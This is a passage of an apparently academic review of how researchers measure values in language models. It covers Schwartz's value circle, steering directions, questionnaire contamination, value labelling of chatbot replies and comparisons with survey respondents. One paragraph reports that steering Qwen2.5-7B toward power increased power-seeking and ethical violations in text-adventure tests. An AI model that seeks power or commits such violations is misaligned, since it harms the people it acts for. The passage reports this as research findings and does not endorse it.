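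This is the best evidence that a model can contain a Schwartz-like layout without being prompted to hold a particular value, because the intrinsic directions contribute to the shared components. But the other half of each pair came from prompts that defined the value. And since the directions come from text, two values that often appear in the same replies will have similar directions, even if the model never has to choose between them.

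*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* adds evidence that such structure can arise before post-training. The study used short scenarios to derive directions for the five original moral foundations, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, which had not been post-trained, all five directions identified the relevant posts better than chance, though only slightly in the weakest cases. Post-training strengthened some foundations and weakened others, depending on the model family.

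Adding these directions to the activations of base and post-trained models shifted MFQ-2 scores steadily in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. It also shifted answers to a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and a question about political ideology in the ways human research predicts. Models can therefore reproduce links between two taxonomies of values as well as links within a single taxonomy.

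### Meaning or motivation

These results may mean that models organise values as people do, so that pursuing one value hinders pursuing its opposite, or that models have learned how value words relate to one another in text. The second reading is plausible because people who only sort values by meaning also produce the circle.

Rozen and colleagues give a reason to doubt the simplest version of it. Texts often present both sides of a dilemma, and earlier studies that counted value words in newspapers and social media didn't always find the relations that Schwartz predicts. But a language model learns much more about a text than which words it contains. It may also have learned Schwartz's circle of values directly from the many articles that describe his theory.

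In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for familiarity with four psychological questionnaires, including the 40-item portrait questionnaire and the MFQ-1. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 when asked which category an item belonged to. When asked to choose answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers would miss by about 2.

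These tests don't separate memory from understanding. Anyone who reads an item about caring for nature can guess that it measures universalism. Recall of an item's wording is better evidence of memory, but the results for recall were mixed. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the average model produced text no closer to the real item (a similarity of 0.31) than a short definition of the item's category was (0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56 and filled in the missing keyword in 79% of items. The portrait questionnaire was one of the two that the models recalled best.

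Contamination is a particular problem for the value prompts. Yehudai and colleagues used descriptions from an article Schwartz co-wrote, and Rozen and colleagues took theirs from another questionnaire based on his theory. A model that recognised the source could reproduce the rest of Schwartz's circle of values by recalling the theory from its training data.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training a model on text without any description of the theory or its questionnaires. If the circle still appeared, the model must have learned it from ordinary language. Testing a model at successive stages of training, as Rozen and colleagues suggest, would show when the circle appears. Neither experiment would show that the values conflict when the model acts.

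That would require tasks in which pursuing one value works against another and the instructions contain no value words. Han, Lim and colleagues come closest. They steered Qwen2.5-7B while it took a test based on text adventure games. Steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. This supports only one of many oppositions between values, and the game describes its choices in words. A full test would steer each of the ten values and measure whether behaviour that serves the other values decreases with their distance from the steered value around the circle.

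### Other languages and flatter structures

Most of this work was in English, but Han, Lim and colleagues also tested prompted directions derived from English on translated questionnaires. Adding these directions raised scores for the intended value by 2.4 points on a six-point scale in English, 2.7 in Spanish, 2.5 in French, 2.0 in Korean and 1.5 in Chinese. So the directions work across languages, but the researchers derived the circular layout only from the English ones. Directions derived separately from Korean or Chinese conversations might be arranged differently.

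None of these studies tests whether a model can reproduce the flattened structure found in many poorer countries. Rozen and colleagues compared every model with an average of 49 groups, and Han, Lim and colleagues compared theirs with the theoretical circle. Flattening would be a useful test because the structure of people's answers varies by country, while the theory's circle does not. A researcher could ask a model to answer as several hundred varied residents of Ukraine and then of Austria, without naming any values. If its answers reflected only the theory or the meanings of the words, the maps of the two countries' answers should be about equally round. If it had learned how people in the two countries differ, the Ukrainian map should be flatter, with self-transcendence and openness to change further apart.

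A flatter Ukrainian map would not settle the question, because a model's training data could also have included descriptions of the flattening. Two equally round maps would be easier to interpret, as long as the simulated residents varied enough for a flat structure to show.

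## Labelling what AI systems say and do with human value categories

Researchers can also build a value profile from what a model says and does when nobody asks about its values. They label its replies or actions with a taxonomy's categories and count the labels. This avoids some weaknesses of questionnaires, such as sensitivity to the order of the answer options, but the profile is accurate only if the labels are. People often disagree about which values a text expresses, and human taxonomies have few categories for the considerations that chatbots express most.

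### From sentences to a profile

Researchers first choose a set of labels and a unit of text, such as a sentence, a post or a whole conversation. People label a sample by hand, a program learns from their labels and labels the rest, and the researchers add up the results. Some skip the training and ask a language model to label the text.

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos that annotators had labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. Under the annotators' guidelines, "We need to do more to protect the environment" expresses the nature part of universalism, and "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" expresses humility. About half of the sentences express no value.

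The annotators also recorded whether a sentence presented the value as fulfilled or obstructed, but Yeste and Rosso, like earlier researchers, merged the two. A label therefore shows that a sentence involves a value, not that its writer endorses it. A chatbot profiled this way could score for power by explaining why a dictator wanted it.

### How accurate the labels are

The usual measure of accuracy, F1, combines precision *P* (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of correct labels that the program finds):

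F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Yeste and Rosso's best program averaged 0.33 across the 19 values. If its precision and recall were equal, two-thirds of its labels would be wrong and it would miss two-thirds of the correct ones. Its score is still far better than chance, since assigning every value to every sentence would average about 0.06.

Deciding whether a sentence expresses any value seems easier, with an F1 of 0.73. Yeste and Rosso conclude that programs can do this reliably, but a program that always answered yes would score 0.67, because half of the sentences express a value.

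Accuracy also varies greatly between values. The table gives examples from one of their simpler programs.

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.58 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.47 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.15 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Rare values are generally harder to detect, but nature and tradition are exceptions because people write about them in distinctive words, such as "climate" and "heritage". Independence of action is more common but has no such distinctive words. A profile built this way may therefore be most accurate for values tied to particular topics.

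Some of the errors are debatable. A sentence about respecting the law can express both societal security and conformity to rules, even if the annotators marked only one. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that they can't fully quantify how subjective the annotations are.

### Using the circle to choose labels

If neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, a program might label text better by taking the circle into account. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested this on the same sentences. Their decoder chooses the set of labels with the highest total score. Each label adds the amount by which its evidence exceeds a threshold, each pair of neighbours adds a bonus of up to 0.1, and each pair of near-opposites subtracts 0.2.

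Suppose the evidence for dominance exceeds its threshold by 1.0 and the evidence for universal concern exceeds its by 0.1. A program that treats the labels independently would assign both. The decoder subtracts 0.2 from the pair's combined score, which gives 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Dominance alone scores 1.0, so the decoder drops universal concern.

The decoder changed the labels on about 2.5% of the test sentences, and the average F1 barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.294. The labels became more coherent, with fewer errors on the far side of the circle. Yeste and Rosso emphasise that this happened only with Schwartz's order, not with a random order or one based on which values occur together in the data. But they measured coherence by distance on Schwartz's circle, which favours a decoder that uses those distances. When they built the circle into the program's training instead, it helped no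 more than a random order did.

Such a decoder would also be a poor choice for testing whether an AI system's values form a circle, because it pushes the labels towards a circular pattern.

### Confusions between neighbouring values

A profile can be accurate even if many individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* that the errors often don't cancel out. They asked 21 language models to identify the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and analysed the 20 models that reliably gave usable answers.

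These models chose the correct value 68% of the time and included it among their top three 89% of the time. The texts were probably easier than average, because Chetvergov and colleagues selected them from the third of candidates on which two other models had agreed. Even so, two human annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts (kappa = 0.58).

In about half of their errors (50.9%), the models confused neighbouring values on the circle, compared with the 24.4% expected from how often each model used each label. Many of the confusions went mainly in one direction.

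| Correct value | Mistaken for | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's replies express universalism and 10% express benevolence. With the error rates in the table, and ignoring other mistakes, the profile would show about 21% and 19%, so a threefold difference would nearly disappear. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mislabelled universalism as benevolence 80% of the time. If it did the labelling, the profile would show much more benevolence than universalism.

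Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four higher-order values removes many of these errors, since universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence. But conservation still made up 27% of the labels when it should have made up 30%, and the share for openness to change was about five percentage points too high.

### Readers who see different values

Correcting a program's errors requires a correct answer, which many texts may not have. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from X (formerly Twitter) expressed each of the 19 values. Each person rated 30 posts, after training and a short test. Raters agreed that a post about how not all disabilities are visible expressed universal concern and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

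The table shows how closely an individual's ratings of a post matched other ratings of it. The figures are average rank correlations across the 19 values.

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.29 |
| A model adjusted to the individual rater | 0.33 |

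The measure overstates disagreement. If two raters each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If neither sees any values, the correlation is undefined, and Epstein and colleagues exclude the pair.

Some of the disagreement is still systematic. The adjusted model, which used each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions, improved on the trained GPT-4o, and it wouldn't have if raters differed only by chance. For eight of the 19 values, how much raters cared about the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. The values a chatbot appears to express may therefore depend partly on who labels its replies, and annotators from different countries may label them differently.

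Annotators agree more closely when the categories are broad and the instructions detailed. In *MAVEN* (2026), eight people rated online content on six societal values, including peace and democracy, using a rubric with 12 indicators for each value. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. But judging whether a text supports democracy is closer to identifying its topic than judging whether it expresses humility is. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) found high agreement about topics but relatively low agreement about Schwartz's values in the same texts.

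A high rate of agreement can hide poor reliability, as with fairness in the ethnographies. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a value, right or duty was relevant to a situation, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.07.

### Taxonomies built from AI output

All these tests used text written by people, for which Schwartz's categories were designed. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead used text written by an AI system. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, took 700,000 conversations that people had with its Claude models during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that required subjective judgement and had Claude name each value in the replies in one to four words.

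This produced 3,307 different values. A program grouped values with similar meanings, then grouped the groups, until five categories remained: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values expressed. The most common individual values were helpfulness (in 23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%), transparency (17%), clarity (17%) and thoroughness (14%).

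Huang and colleagues report that each of Schwartz's values seems to have an equivalent in this taxonomy, but few of the human schemes they examined include values such as logical coherence. They match intellectual curiosity to stimulation, for instance, and some professional values could count as achievement, so less than half of what Claude expressed may fall outside Schwartz's circle. Transparency, clarity and thoroughness are harder to place.

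Part of the gap comes from how values are defined. Schwartz counts only goals that guide a life, while Huang and colleagues count any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, which includes standards of good work. The same method would probably often find clarity and professionalism in an accountant's emails. Claude's users also mostly expressed values of this kind. After authenticity, their most common were efficiency, clarity, professionalism and directness. Practical values may therefore be prominent as much because of the work people bring to a chatbot as because the chatbot is an AI.

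The labelling instructions probably contributed as well, because they told Claude to look for places where the assistant helps users achieve what they value, which makes helpfulness easy to find. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time, but accepting a suggested label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* describes a different method, based on the idea that language has words for every important value. One program extracts statements that express values from text written by language models, and another names the values behind them. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers scored 33 models on the remaining values under 21 prompts, which gave 693 sets of scores. They then grouped values whose scores rose and fell together.

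| | Claude conversations | 33 models |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for grouping values | Similar meaning | Correlated scores |
| Broad categories | Practical, epistemic, social, protective, personal | Social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence, rationality |

Both lists have a category for reasoning and at least one for other people's welfare. But the Claude taxonomy has no top-level category for risk-taking, and the other list has none for practical service. On this evidence, "AI values" are no more a natural set of categories than human values are.

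The paper presenting the second list reports that its five factors fit models' scores better than Schwartz's values do and better predict which of two models is safer. These results are a reasonable argument for using the factors to predict safety. But the prompts steered the models towards particular values, so the factors partly reflect the researchers' choice of those values.

### Pleasure and security for whom

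Some human value categories may have no clear meaning for a model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" is very informative about its properties or behaviour. Hedonism means valuing one's own pleasure, which a model may be unable to feel. Personal security raises a similar problem, since a chatbot has no body to keep safe.

A chatbot that recommends a spa weekend promotes pleasure, and one that tells a user to lock the door promotes security, but in each case the user benefits. If the advice reveals a motive, that motive is closer to benevolence. So although Huang and colleagues found equivalents of Schwartz's values in Claude's replies, this doesn't show that Claude has those goals for itself. Annotators could record who benefits as well as which value the text expresses, to distinguish a model that recommends pleasure from one that seeks it.

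### Counting values and ranking them

How often a value appears also depends on what people ask. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Suppose a model expresses empathy in 40% of advice conversations and 2% of business ones. If a tenth of its conversations are advice and the rest are business, empathy appears in 5.8% of them. If half are advice, it appears in 21%, although the model hasn't changed.

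Users also directly influence the values Claude expresses. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value about 20% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user. To compare two models' priorities, researchers would need to give them the same requests, or at least adjust for the mix of tasks.

### Stated values and enacted values

Huang and colleagues separately extracted the values that Claude stated outright. These were mostly ethical and epistemic, such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty, and Claude stated them more often when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted. Claude strongly resisted users in only 3% of conversations. A profile based on explicit statements would therefore overrepresent the values Claude states in disputes relative to those it follows in routine work. A value can guide a reply without being stated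 in it, so this difference isn't evidence that Claude acts against what it says.

Models' questionnaire answers didn't match their advice in Jung and colleagues' study or their behaviour in the study of the 240-item questionnaire. Labelling behaviour avoids relying on such answers, but it needs more interpretation. An AI agent that refuses to share a file may be protecting someone's privacy or obeying a rule. A researcher could test this by removing the rule and checking whether the agent still refuses. Huang and colleagues analysed conversations, where the behaviour is mostly text, so the "demonstrated" values they report don't show what Claude would do when acting on its own.

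### Why use a human scheme at all

Researchers can compare Claude's replies, another model's replies and people's writing if they label all three with the same fixed set of 19 human values. A taxonomy built from Claude's output has no category for a value that Claude never expresses, even if that value is common in another model's output or important to people in Ghana. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to other AI systems.

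They also show that the contrast isn't absolute. Once they had built a taxonomy, they could apply it to new data, and they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3 Opus. Other researchers could do the same with a rival company's model or with human professionals doing similar work. But a shared list of categories doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a program that mislabels universalism as benevolence in human writing may do so at a different rate in a chatbot's.

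Researchers could keep Schwartz's categories for comparison, add some for epistemic and practical values, and let annotators answer "none". Without a "none" option, an annotator has to put a chatbot's clarity under achievement, conformity or some other value that doesn't quite fit, and the profile doesn't show how often this happened. The option makes a difference even for human writing. When Chetvergov and colleagues were selecting their texts, one model first assigned each candidate a value. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, was allowed to answer "none" and did so for 12% to 31% of the candidates, depending on the value.

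## Structure or priorities as a common yardstick for AI

If people everywhere share a value structure, researchers can use its axes to describe where an AI model stands in relation to people. Whether people also rank values the same way is a separate question. If they do, researchers could use that ranking as a standard for what a model should prioritize, but they would also have to assume that models ought to share human priorities, which surveys cannot establish.

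### What coordinates and standards require

Values can serve as coordinates only if the content and structure claims hold. People in each population have to tell the categories apart and relate them in roughly the same way, or a position on an axis will mean different things in different places. They don't have to agree on what matters most, and coordinates are most informative when they disagree, because an axis on which everyone scored the same couldn't place a model closer to one population than another.

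The questionnaire also has to work the same way for models as for people. *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, a study of ethical dilemmas in primary care, cites evidence that Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire has configural and metric invariance across 49 cultural groups. Comparing averages requires the stricter standard of scalar invariance, and the evidence doesn't cover language models. The researchers say they measured "value-like constructs" to avoid suggesting that models have genuine values.

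A common standard for AI requires shared value priorities. The same ranking of values has to hold within most populations and across different questionnaires. So far, only the placement of benevolence near the top and power at the bottom comes close to meeting both conditions.

Neither claim implies the other, as the invented ratings of tradition, security and stimulation illustrated.

Even a ranking that everyone shared wouldn't settle what an AI system should value. That would take a further premise, such as that an AI system should have the same priorities as the people it serves. A democratic argument for this premise is that developers otherwise choose the system's priorities themselves, and a ranking based on tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries is harder to dismiss as one company's taste.

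But the people in these surveys rated what matters in their own lives, not what they want from a machine. The two could differ, just as someone who loves excitement may want a cautious surgeon. Schwartz and Bardi attribute self-direction's high place in the common ranking partly to a group's need to keep its members satisfied and contributing. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot doesn't have to be satisfied to keep contributing, so this part of their explanation also gives no reason to want a chatbot to rank self-direction highly.

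A shared structure is even less useful as a standard. At most, it supports the prediction that if a model's values are related to one another as people's are, training it to value power more will probably make it value people's welfare less. That could help a developer anticipate the side effects of training, but not decide which values to strengthen.

### A worked profile

All the scores in this example are invented, including the human ones. A model completes a values questionnaire and scores 5.5 for self-transcendence, 4.8 for openness to change, 4.0 for conservation and 3.2 for self-enhancement. Its positions on the two broad contrasts that Rudnev and colleagues describe are

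Growth versus Self-Protection: (5.5 + 4.8) − (4.0 + 3.2) = 3.1

Social versus Person Focus: (5.5 + 4.0) − (4.8 + 3.2) = 1.5

A habit of rating everything highly doesn't affect either contrast because it raises both pairs of scores equally, but using the ends of the scale affects both. Doubling the distances between the four scores, for example, would double both contrasts.

To interpret the 3.1, a researcher needs to compare it with people's scores. Suppose people in countries A and B both average 0.5 on the Growth contrast, but individual scores vary much more in A than in B.

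| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Model's distance from the average | 1.7 standard deviations | 4.3 standard deviations |
| People who score higher than the model, if scores are normally distributed | About 4% | About 1 in 130,000 |

The same answers fall within the ordinary range in country A and look extreme in country B. Real countries could differ like this, because the Growth contrast varies less where the circle of values is flatter, as it is in many poorer countries. The samples from some poorer European countries also lack the model's combination of high self-transcendence and high openness to change. Standardising scores within each country could therefore make a model look more foreign to poorer countries even if the averages were identical.

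Reporting the raw gap of 2.6 points avoids this problem but doesn't show how much rarer such a gap is in country B, so it would be better to report the gap in standard deviations as well. Researchers should also check how much of a small standard deviation is measurement error. If people in country B hardly differ on the contrast, most of the 0.6 could be noise, and the figure of 4.3 would be a poor measure of how the model compares with them.

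Coordinates and standards can also lead to different conclusions about the same models. A second model that scores 4.5, 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2 ranks the four values in the same order as the first, so a standard based on ranking would treat the two as equally good. Coordinates would show a difference between them, because the second model's Growth contrast is only 0.4, almost exactly the human average.

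### Comparing models with survey respondents

The simplest method is to give models the questionnaire that people took. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) gave it ten times to each of four chatbots from 2023, all now out of date, and compared their scores with those of the 53,472 people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study. All four gave more weight than people did to universalism and self-direction, and less to achievement, power and security.

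Each chatbot was prompted to rate how well the items matched the personality its creators wanted it to have, so the answers may describe its developer's presumed intentions. Still, the profiles strongly predicted how the chatbots responded to dilemmas in mental health care.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues conclude that the divergence from human values raises ethical concerns about using such models in mental health care. The divergence alone can't support that conclusion. They also argue that a model that puts universalism first might encourage unconditional acceptance when this is clinically unwise. But that argument rests on what patients need, and would be just as strong if most people also put universalism first.

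The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites this study, among others, for the finding that models tend to favour conservation values, including security. This can be consistent with the low scores for security, because a model may rate security above most of its other values and still rate it lower than people do.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each and only in English, and used its most frequent answers. For one person and one question, the similarity score is

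1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If the person answers 4 and the model answers 2 on a six-option question, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The researchers then averaged the scores over the questions that every model answered.

Swedes were closest to the models on average, and Bulgarians were furthest. The difference between them was 0.09, or about half a point per question on a six-point scale. Richer, better-educated and less religious people also tended to be closer to the models, but adjusting for 15 social and demographic characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries.

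The results depend heavily on which questions are used. With the full set of questions, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how close individuals were to a model. With only the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz's values, it explained much less for most models. Some of the other questions are about gender equality and homosexuality, and most models either refuse to answer them or favour equal rights. So the models may be closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians partly because of their opinions on such issues rather than their basic values.

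Answers near the middle of the scale also tend to get higher scores. On a six-option question, a model that answers 3 scores at least 0.5 with every person, while a model that answers 1 can score as low as 0.17. Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model, which tended to choose the middle, had the two highest averages (0.75 and 0.71). Wightman and colleagues found that people's use of extreme answers doesn't explain the main differences between groups, but the scores are still a poor guide to which model is most like people.

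Many similar studies use the World Values Survey. Wightman and colleagues avoided it partly because models have probably seen its questions and results during training. They also cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who warned that its value scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If that is right, coordinates based on those scales fail the most basic requirement for comparing cultures in much of the world.

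Comparisons between models seem to be more robust than comparisons with people. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a scheme for comparing national cultures closely associated with the World Values Survey. Each question offers two legitimate courses of action, and a model's score is the proportion of its choices at one end of an axis. The models kept broadly the same order when the researchers changed the role, topic, language or temperature, though scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale.

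Such shifts matter more when models are compared with a fixed human average. Suppose three models score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, and people average 0.60. If a change of role adds 0.2 to every model's score, the models stay in the same order, but all three now score above the human average instead of just one.

### Letting models decide what a question measures

To express answers to 242 World Values Survey questions as scores on Schwartz's ten values, Zhang and colleagues had five language models vote on which values each question measures.

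One question is about how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and the paper mentions no other value for it. Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one is close to, seems a much more natural choice. Under the models' mapping, an AI system that rates friends "very important" will look more adventurous and more obedient.

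The paper treats unanimous votes as a sign of high confidence, but voting corrects only mistakes that the models don't share. If five models each misclassify 30% of questions independently, the majority will be wrong on about 16%, but if they all make the same mistakes, it will be wrong on 30%. Language models do share some mistakes, such as a tendency to label universalism as benevolence.

Assigning one question to two values also distorts the structure. Suppose the stimulation and conformity scores are each the average of four questions, with one question shared, and answers to different questions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The two scores then correlate at +0.25, because their covariance is 1/16 of a single question's variance and each score's variance is 1/4 of it. Schwartz's theory puts these values on opposing sides of the circle, so the shared question weakens the contrast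 the coordinates are meant to measure.

The human results suggest that the mapping doesn't measure all the values it names. Power ranked second in the worldwide average, after universalism, but it ranks last on average when people answer Schwartz's own questionnaire. The power score may also depend on very few questions, since most of the published changes in it are multiples of about 0.17, the step size that averaging two four-option questions would produce.

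Zhang and colleagues don't mention centring the scores either. About 24% of people fell into a group that scored low on all ten values. Their low scores may reflect how they answer surveys more than what they care about.

Stimulation was the highest-scoring value for nine of the 12 models that the paper lists as closed-source. This is weak evidence that they value excitement above everything else, because a value's score depends on how easy its questions are to endorse. Comparing the models with people is more informative, since both answered the same questions. These 12 models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with an average distance of 0.53 among people. They answered the survey differently from most people, but the mapping of questions to values makes it hard to tell which values the difference concerns. The mapping also affects the size of the difference, because a question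 assigned to several values counts several times.

Researchers can instead use human answers to link questions to values. *Value Portrait* (2025) correlates people's responses to its items with their scores on Schwartz's questionnaire. It reports that models with enhanced reasoning consistently score higher on universalism and benevolence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's universalism score, for instance, rose from 0.47 to 0.65 in its reasoning version. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step reasoning mainly raised hedonism and achievement and left self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) largely unchanged. The two studies use the same ten value names but reach different conclusions about how reasoning changes a model's values. Their mappings from questions to values may not be the only cause, because they also used different models and ways of inducing reasoning.

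A narrower task may reduce these problems. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), people chose and ranked the values behind their answers about particular situations, and GPT-5.4 assigned each value to exactly one of Schwartz's ten. This prevents double counting, and classifying a named value is probably easier than classifying a survey question. But the instructions did not include a "none" option.

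### Four positions on a common scheme

The best argument for profiling all models with the same taxonomy is that results could then accumulate. Didenko and colleagues review 14 instruments for measuring models' values or cultural orientation. Several use Schwartz's values, and others use the Inglehart–Welzel map or Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The review describes these three frameworks as "mutually non-translatable" because a score for self-direction, for instance, has no equivalent on an axis from sacred to secular. A regulator couldn't compare two companies' models if each company had used a different framework. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) makes a similar case for standard surveys, arguing that other sources of data on values lack the surveys' broad coverage of countries and shared measurement structure.

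The main drawback of a shared taxonomy is that anything it leaves out is missing from every profile, including the standards of clarity and good reasoning that chatbots often express. Profiles that share a taxonomy may also be less comparable than expected. Didenko and colleagues describe STONIC, a benchmark that measures Schwartz's values with both a questionnaire and free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation between the two sets of results for the same model was only 0.04. Researchers would therefore have to agree on an instrument as well as a taxonomy.

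Others keep universal categories but compare each model with a local norm. This fits the human evidence well, since populations share a structure more widely than they share priorities. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether prompts that name a country move four models towards that country's answers in the World Values Survey. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses individuals' profiles as targets instead. It starts with 959 Americans who completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire and selects 152 whose priorities differ as much as possible. Local norms also make measurement easier in one respect, because a researcher who compares a model only with Ghanaians doesn't need Ghanaian and Swedish averages to be comparable. The questionnaire must still work the same way for the model as for Ghanaians.

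Deciding whose norm counts is difficult. Most of the variation in values lies within countries, so a national average describes many citizens poorly. People's own values can also differ from those they attribute to their community, which is why *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* records both. A model adjusted to the attributed values might only reproduce a misperception, such as the German students' possibly cynical view of their compatriots. A ranking also doesn't become a standard just because it is local, since some people will object to the prevailing norm where they live, and a survey can't show that they are wrong.

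A third approach is to report several taxonomies side by side. Each covers something the others leave out, as the Turkish comparison of moral foundations and Morality-as-Cooperation showed. Zheng and colleagues combine three taxonomies in their 140 statements. Each statement has one main Schwartz value, which fixes its place on the circle, and can have several labels from the other two taxonomies. They treat their human results as a reference for one instrument and one sample rather than as a universal morality.

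Using several taxonomies makes results harder to summarise and allows selective reporting. Schwartz's ten values, the seven cooperative morals, the three ethics and the six moral foundations make 26 categories. If a researcher tests two identical models for a difference in each category, with a 5% false-alarm risk per test, they should expect 1.3 false alarms on average. A company could also publicise only the taxonomy that made its model look best, unless it had to say in advance which results it would report. And when the taxonomies disagree, there is no rule for combining their results.

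The last position is to do without a common scheme. Nobody has shown that questionnaires designed for people measure the same things in language models. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that human scales may miss features that models have and people don't, and they call for methods designed for language models. Someone who holds this view might instead test specific behaviour, such as whether a medical chatbot admits uncertainty. They could still compare models with people, because Wightman and colleagues' similarity score works question by question, without categories.

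Without shared categories, though, researchers would struggle to connect their results. A finding about a medical chatbot's honesty and one about a coding agent's obedience wouldn't give them a description they could compare with another model's. They would also still have to choose which questions to ask, and in Wightman and colleagues' study that choice changed how much a person's country seemed to matter.
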